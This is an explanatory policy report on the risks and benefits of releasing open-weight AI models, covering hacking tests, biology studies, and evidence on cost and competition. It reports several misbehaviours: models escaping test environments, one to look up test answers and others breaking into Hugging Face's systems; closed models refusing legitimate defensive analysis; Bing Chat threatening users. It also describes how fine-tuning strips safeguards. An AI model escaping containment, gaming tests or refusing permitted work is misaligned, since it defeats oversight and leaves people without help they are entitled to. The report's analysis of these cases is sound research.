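The other inputs come mostly from expert judgement. Nobody can observe how many people would attempt an attack if it became easier, or how often success in a test would carry over to a real attack. Experts also have to forecast how quickly defenders will adapt and how much damage a kind of attack that has never happened would do. Most developers avoid these questions by setting thresholds for what a model can do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such thresholds stand in for risk but include no estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be.

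*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to put numbers on the whole chain. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. It then estimates how much risk the models add. Readers can dispute each number separately, an advantage over a general verdict of "low risk". But errors multiply along the chain. If three inputs are guesses, and each could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. A reported increase of 0.5 percentage points might really be about 0.02 or more than 13.

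## What tests of open models have found

Since 2025, government institutes and AI companies have published many tests of what open-weight models can do. A test is evidence that a model can perform a certain task under certain conditions. It does not show that anyone uses the model to cause harm, or that keeping the weights private would have prevented that harm. People often merge these three claims, although tests of ability are plentiful, records of misuse are patchy, and hardly anyone has managed to measure the harm that a release added.

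Most of the published government tests concern hacking. Hacking is easier to test safely than weapons work because researchers can build a network, let a model attack it and see how far it gets.

### The gap in hacking ability

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and the best closed models have always beaten the best open ones. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of the capability gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* To estimate the gap, AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model whose results are closest to a given open model's, and counts the months between the two releases.

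The July comparison covered two open models that seemed likely to lead in hacking when they came out: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave them 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) each.

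At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses built into it. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to plan and carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

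AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was at the upper end, 7 months behind, and V4-Pro was even further behind on the simulated network.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It treats the simulated network as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, since it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking, or assuming that open models will match the most recent advances of closed models on the same schedule.

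A short gap in time can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps AISI had seen. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, but it compared the model with newer ones too, using ExploitBench. This test has 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind Opus 4.6 but scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which had appeared only two months before GLM-5.2.

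In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It solved 40% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which was three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, solved 49.5%.

### Two readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The delay gave the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, a few days to test the model while it was still closed. They published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

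| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The second row shows the number of times a model achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. This is the most serious result an attack on software can have, and Kimi K3 never achieved it. On the simulated network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

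The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on Moonshot's hosted version, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. Small differences in that score mean little, since GLM-5.2 got 24% in these tests but 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

Much of the press coverage was reassuring, with headlines such as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* added a possible explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. If this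 hypothesis is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow down the open models that copy them, but low scores on one kind of task could have other causes.

People who read the result as a warning could point to the one completed attack. The institutes wrote that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. Even a model that usually fails could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. One success in ten runs is too little data to establish the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, though someone who attacks many small companies can move on to the next.

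The table is also too reassuring because it overstates how much more hacking help an ordinary customer could get from a leading US model than from K3. The institutes switched off the US models' usual filters to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets versions with the filters on.

Clark took the more pessimistic view in *Import AI 465*, before the joint test came out. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Moonshot. He argued that most AI policy assumes a few companies whose services governments can influence, and that publishing a model as strong as K3 would end that situation. He also expected large benefits. He suspected that K3's developers had tuned it to do well on popular tests, and that this had somewhat worsened its performance elsewhere.

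Test scores can also be wrong because a model cheats. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 got out of a closed-off test environment and looked up a test's answers online. Testers who miss such behaviour will overrate a model's skill at the intended task, though the ability to break out is itself worrying.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro closes much of the distance

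The reassuring interpretation of K3 lasted about three months. Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

AISI then compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to perform at about the level of Claude Mythos 5.

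The easiest of the three networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside the network. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. That is too few attempts to show which model is better. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and has only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never succeeded but came within two steps of doing so, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

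Neither model broke into the third network, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. The network's designers planted no weaknesses, and a security review had found no way in. Two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since broken into it. So by the time an open model caught up with Mythos 5, the best closed models were already more capable.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the gap had barely changed since July, but the models attackers could download had changed a great deal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of late 2026's best closed models during 2027.

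These networks still had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and no cloud services. Martin quotes AISI's warning that success on the first two does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI did not test how well K3.1 Pro develops new attacks from software flaws, K3's weakest area. The only evidence of improvement there is Moonshot's own test.

### Biology

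Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, so researchers use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems, or real experiments with harmless material.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate what a skilled and well-funded attacker could make of the model after downloading the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned private copies to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, according to Zhang. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

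OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, and went ahead. Its reasoning depended on other open models already being nearly as good. The result is now over a year old and is of little use to a government assessing the open models of late 2026, though the method remains more useful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, apart from gpt-oss, they knew of no leading open model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

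Newer government results on biology are limited. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures GLM-5.2's safeguards, not its knowledge of biology.

Findings about closed models are an indirect warning about open ones. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but it may not have matched it in biology. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, an older model, and nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in biology.

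AI models that help novices answer questions do not always help them succeed in the laboratory. The trial mentioned earlier, in which AI models made novices far more accurate, tested them only on biosecurity questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory work. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps needed to build a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

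The two trials measured different things. A model can supply a fact at once, but it can't do the laboratory work, and a beginner may not notice what has gone wrong or know what to ask. The laboratory study does not prove that AI gives no help, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025. Both trials studied novices, so neither shows how much a trained microbiologist would gain.

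### Whether safeguards can outlast a release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, only safeguards built into the weights can remain. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some also try "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from the model.

Both are easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that people have consistently reversed even the most advanced versions within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of new defences often say they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only a few hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to make the model worse at everything else.

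An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's test, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a criminal purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied when asked again, and K3.1 Pro refused none of them.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because a little fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than earlier defences had, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but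 it also removed many harmless documents.

Later work on filtering has given mixed results. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent simpler behaviour such as abusive language, and it has failed for some very narrow scientific topics. OpenAI tried filtering for gpt-oss, but it had no useful effect. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is hard to say why some filters work better than others.

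A filtered model can also get the missing information from outside sources. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such material themselves. Filtering may make them worse at finding and judging it, as beginners are compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this with large models.

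Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle, because that much fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also has to find suitable training material, and researchers don't know how hard that is in practice.

Hacking is a particularly difficult case, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a program also helps its owner repair it. Moonshot has made the only large-scale attempt so far to filter hacking material out of a model's training. It did this for K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim as not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks and a similar model without the filter solved 90.5%, so the filter doubled the failure rate. But K3.1 Pro still solved more than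 twice as many tasks as K3, because the rest of its training had improved it so much. It then matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, despite the filter. K3.1 Pro's scores are for the model as released, before anyone had tried to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that make the risks of open models harder to manage, and group them by the stage at which they arise.

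| Stage | Problems | What researchers don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter huge collections in many languages; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training | 3 | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using dangerous material that it looks up |
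| Testing | 4 | How to standardise tests of altered models; which alterations represent the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | How to keep part of a model secret on the developer's server; how to make that fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to recognise a model in use, work out what it descends from and verify how someone trained it |

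The problems in testing affect governments most directly. The reports that accompany most leading open models leave out tests of altered versions, so a regulator who relies on them doesn't learn what a model can do after an attacker has changed it. AISI and CAISI mostly tested unaltered models too. CAISI says its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Nobody knows which alterations to test. Besides fine-tuning, people can merge two models, compress a model or delete parts of it, and a defence that survives one change may fail after another.

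Releasing a model in stages lets the developer change its mind before publishing the weights, an advantage that no change to the weights can offer. Moonshot did a simple version of this with K3 and K3.1 Pro, running each as a hosted service for about a week and a half before the date it had set for publishing the weights. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 within that time. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about a month after Moonshot published the weights, too late to affect the release.

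More ambitious versions would let outsiders work with a model before they have all of it. A developer could keep some of the layers on its own server, but attackers have easily reconstructed the missing part of small models. The developer could also encrypt the model so that nobody can run it without the developer's help, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than K3's 2.8 trillion.

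### From ability to harm

The clearest evidence that people use open models to do harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The case that releasing models added to the harm is also strongest for images. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of fake sexual images considerable. There is still no good estimate of how many of these images would exist if nobody had published open image models.

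The evidence of misuse is much weaker for text models. People have posted thousands of versions with the safeguards removed, and researchers have found some fine-tuned specifically for malicious work. But the availability of an unrestricted model does not prove that anyone has used it to commit a crime. Novelists and security researchers also want such models, and download counts do not distinguish their uses from criminal ones.

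There are a few confirmed attacks that used open models. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malicious software called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to officials. Once on a computer, the software sent requests to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service, then ran the commands the model returned to collect information and copy documents. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group known as APT28. This was real misuse of an open model, but the case does not show that the attack would have failed without Qwen, because a competent hacker could have written the same commands without help. The attackers also used a hosted copy of the model, which the host could have cut off.

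Another case from 2025 shows how easily people confuse what a model can do with what it has been used for. In August the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and this program used gpt-oss to write its attack code. The program was an experiment by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded a copy to a public site that checks files for malicious software. The experiment showed that an open model could run such an attack, but there were no victims.

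To show that a release caused harm, an investigator would have to identify the model, establish that it made a difference to the attack, and rule out that the attackers would have succeeded with another model or ordinary tools. No published case involving hacking or biological weapons meets this standard. Police and security companies rarely have the records even to identify the model. Comparing attacks before and after a release would not isolate its effect either, because closed models, other open models and defences also change over the same period.

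That is weak evidence of safety. Most of the documented cases involve models from 2025, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for about a month when AISI published its results on the model. That is hardly enough time to investigate a serious attack and trace it to a model, let alone to determine whether the attackers needed it.

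## Estimating the benefits of open release

NTIA's test for limiting access also requires estimating a release's benefits. Companies that gain from open models make much of the public case for those benefits.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known recent statement of the case for open release is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026) and four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware). The letter had 25 signers at first and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

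The signers argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They expected more competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers. They also argued that customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that defenders could use models as capable as the attackers'. They did not estimate the size of any of these benefits. The signers conceded that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They asked the US government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

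A company's business helps predict its position on open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Hosting companies earn money from models that others paid to train, and software firms want cheaper AI to build into their products. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, but Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not.

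These interests also affect the evidence, though they don't make the claims false. Hugging Face counts downloads, Mozilla surveyed developers, and the best-known study of savings has an author affiliated with the Linux Foundation. All three organisations signed the letter.

### Lower cost

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, so companies can compete to sell access to it. In September 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

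In AISI's July 2026 hacking tests, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared models in pairs, on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

The two measures differ because each run had the same token limit. A run's price mostly reflects the price of tokens, however far the model gets. The price of a solved task also depends on how many tokens the model needs and how often it fails. If an open model costs $4 an attempt and succeeds one time in five, each success costs $20 on average. A closed model that costs $10 an attempt and always succeeds is cheaper per success. AISI's figures per task leave out the effect of failures because they cover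 only tasks that neither model failed. They also use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives a broader comparison of what each model cost to run through the same large set of tests in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole test set |
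|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six. The cheapest was a closed model, so a regulator can't assume that an open model will save money on every job. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the market, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability.

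### The $24.8 billion estimate

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to estimate the total savings available from open models, using prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Even so, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

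For each closed model in each week from June to August, the researchers looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test. When they found one, they simulated moving all of the closed model's users to it, which lowered average prices by about 71% and raised test scores by about 14%. In a market they estimated at $35.1 billion, this would have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. Other assumptions gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

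The estimate shows what customers could have saved if price and test scores were all that mattered. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can be significant. Customers may also have valued reliability or a supplier they could hold liable. Some could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model instead. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, so the total depends on its users being typical.

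Nagle and Yue also calculated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed and they had instead bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This figure is closer to what a government needs to know, because it compares the world with and without open models. The estimate is probably too low, since it assumes closed models would have cost the same without open competitors. It also leaves out privately run copies, fine-tuned versions and what other developers learn from a release. Use of open models has grown a great deal since the estimate was made.

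### Competition

Open models may lower prices even for people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open alternative limits what a closed provider can charge, even if no customer switches to it.

The market has become less concentrated. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) measured concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares in percent, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du also found that prices began falling faster in May 2024, and attributes the change to competition. But DeepSeek's cheap open model V2 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o both came out that month, and the study's sixty price records are too few to separate their effects. Prices of the most expensive models followed no clear downward trend.

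Nobody knows what closed models would cost today if no company had published weights. Future competition depends on companies continuing to publish them. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that a developer's short-term gains from openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so releases depend on hopes of later profit.

### What adoption figures show

Usage on OpenRouter moved sharply towards open models in 2026. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of tokens in one week of January and 23% in one week of July. Their weekly traffic still almost tripled over those six months, but the total grew nearly eightfold. The other 77% in July included some closed models from other companies. An investor's blog, Tunguz, put open models at 69% of the tokens it could classify in 2026. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah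 and colleagues, 2025) found that their share was about a third in late 2025.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Tokens are also a poor measure of value. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models had about 21% of the tokens but 4% of the revenue. A wordy model also uses more tokens for the same job. Aubakirova and colleagues found that much of the traffic was role-play, which may please users but won't appear in productivity figures.

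Download counts are an even weaker measure of benefits. Meta advertised 1.2 billion downloads of its Llama models, but that figure counts requests for the files by people and software, not users. One engineer's automated system may download the same model every day, while a single downloaded copy may serve a million customers or never run.

### Sensitive data and independent research

According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), running a model locally keeps confidential records in-house and avoids the delay of contacting a data centre, which matters for a vehicle or a rescue drone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data.

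The privacy benefit disappears if the customer uses an open model through an outside host, because the records still leave the customer's own systems. A downloaded model also comes with no support contract and no supplier to sue, which Taboga thinks will deter banks, health services and public bodies. No study has counted the organisations that run open models privately, or examined what they would do without them.

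Researchers benefit from a model that stays the same. A company can alter a closed model at any time, so an experiment may give different results a month later. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) argues that only open weights make full reproduction possible. It also cites a team that spent an average of nearly $3,000 on paid model access to test one database system in a single scenario. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's transparency team, needs access to the weights.

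Counting the papers that use an open model would overstate how much its release helped research, since many could have used an older open model or a closed one. A better count would include only studies that needed the new weights, but nobody seems to have made one.

### Cyber defence and security of supply

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. According to Brookings, a compressed version of GLM-5.2 then provided valuable information about how the intrusion happened.

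This is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. But it is a single case, and nobody has estimated how much longer the investigation would have taken without the open model. A model that analyses attacks for defenders also helps attackers. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to test how much open models help each group.

Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). The following month Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. After Moonshot published K3's weights, other hosts could serve the customers it had turned away.

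Keeping an open model as a backup works like insurance against an interruption in service. Its yearly value is roughly the chance of an interruption times the loss it would cause, minus the cost of keeping the backup ready. No one has reliable figures for that chance. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, so the loss could be large. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) says that countries adopting open models may still depend on foreign chips and cloud companies.

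### What a closed service could provide instead

Many customers never handle the weights and want answers at a reasonable price, which a closed service can provide. The service also comes with software, support and a contract, which Taboga thinks account for much of what customers pay for. The provider can promise not to keep customers' data, offer researchers a version that does not change, and relax its filters for defenders whose identity it has checked. AISI and CAISI have already tested US models with the usual filters off.

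Each of these arrangements depends on the provider's consent, and Hugging Face had little time to negotiate when it needed help during an attack. A provider also can't promise to keep a service running if its government orders it to stop. Closed access is therefore a good substitute for open weights in most everyday uses, but a weak one for work that must stay on private machines or continue if a supplier is lost.

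Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the industry letter in a company post on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses, and he said the company had never advocated banning them. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a capable model might work quickly while a vaccine programme took years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could measure some of the risks of a release, but not its benefits.

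### Marginal benefit

The marginal benefit of a release is the good it adds to what people could already do. It is harder to measure than a test score, which a laboratory can produce in a week, because it depends on many people's later decisions. For example, a cheaper medical service may depend on the released model, a fine-tuned version, a new chip and two years of work by hospital staff, and nobody can say how much of the saving is due to the original weights.

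The effect of a single release on share prices is hard to isolate. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Moonshot launched K3, shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Investors seem to have expected tougher competition, but Taboga warns that company earnings, a fall in chip shares and renewed conflict between the US and Iran also moved markets. Moonshot had also not yet published K3's weights, so the falls don't measure the added effect of publishing them.

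A regulator should use the same baseline for benefits as for risks. In an invented example, an insurer pays $100,000 a year to sort claims with a closed model. An existing open model would do the work for $30,000, and a new one for $20,000. The new model's marginal benefit is $80,000 a year if the baseline includes only closed models, but $10,000 if it also includes the existing open one. If the developer would otherwise keep the weights private and offer the same work as a service for $24,000, publishing them adds $4,000, plus whatever the insurer gains from keeping its data in-house. The insurer saves nothing directly if it never switches.

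Estimates of a model's risks and benefits should use the same baseline. An official who compares its risks with those of existing open models, but its benefits with a world that has only closed ones, will make the release look better than it is. The reverse comparison will make it look too dangerous. Both estimates should also cover the same period, because a better open model may arrive within weeks and reduce the added risks and benefits of the earlier one.

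Different benefits need different measurements, each made with and without the new release:

| Benefit | What a regulator could measure |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | The full cost of the same finished work, including failures, staff and hardware |
| Competition | Changes in rivals' prices after the weights come out |
| Private use | Work that organisations could not send to an outside service or do with an older open model |
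| Research | Studies that needed the new weights |
| Cyber defence | How fast security teams find and stop a staged attack |
| Security of supply | Losses that a ready replacement would prevent |

Officials could estimate the benefits for cyber defence by adapting the uplift trials that researchers use to measure risk. They would give some security teams the new open model and others the best tools already available, including closed services with their normal filters. A second trial, with people playing attackers, would show whether the release helped attackers more than defenders.

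## Whether to act before the evidence is settled

Estimates of the risks and benefits of releasing a model's weights have wide margins of error, and new models keep appearing while researchers try to improve the estimates. In 2024, NTIA advised monitoring open weights but not restricting them yet. Supporters of this approach think a hasty rule can do lasting damage, while critics think a government can wait too long for proof.

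### The case for waiting

In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing law until they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors took the milder view that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, which would presumably include a ban on publishing weights. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both pieces in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to criticise the approach.

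Early rules can end up protecting large companies, because testing and legal fees take a bigger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics worry about regulatory capture, in which safety rules make it harder for competitors to release models. A rule that covers only models costing over $100 million to train avoids part of this problem, since few small firms could afford to train one. But small firms also build on large open models, so the rule still hurts them if it leads a developer to keep its weights private.

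A restriction can also stop the research that would show whether it was needed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Officials may also target the wrong danger. The definition in Biden's 2023 executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights, so it left out the much smaller image generators behind the best-documented harm from open models. Trump was able to revoke that order with a signature, but a statute stays in force until legislators vote to change it, even if its threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

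Supporters of evidence-based policy, including Bommasani, want governments to act in the meantime. They would encourage developers and outside experts to test models before release, and to disclose who paid for the tests and how long the testers had. They would require large developers to tell both officials and the public more about their safety practices. They also want a system for reporting incidents, and legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith. A researcher who bypasses a safeguard to study it may break the developer's terms of service and lose access.

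Meanwhile, governments could strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as more secure software and checks on buyers of biological materials. They could also agree in advance how they would respond to particular findings, much as NTIA proposed. People may be able to agree on what to do if a danger appears even when they disagree about when it will.

### The case against waiting

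Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure.

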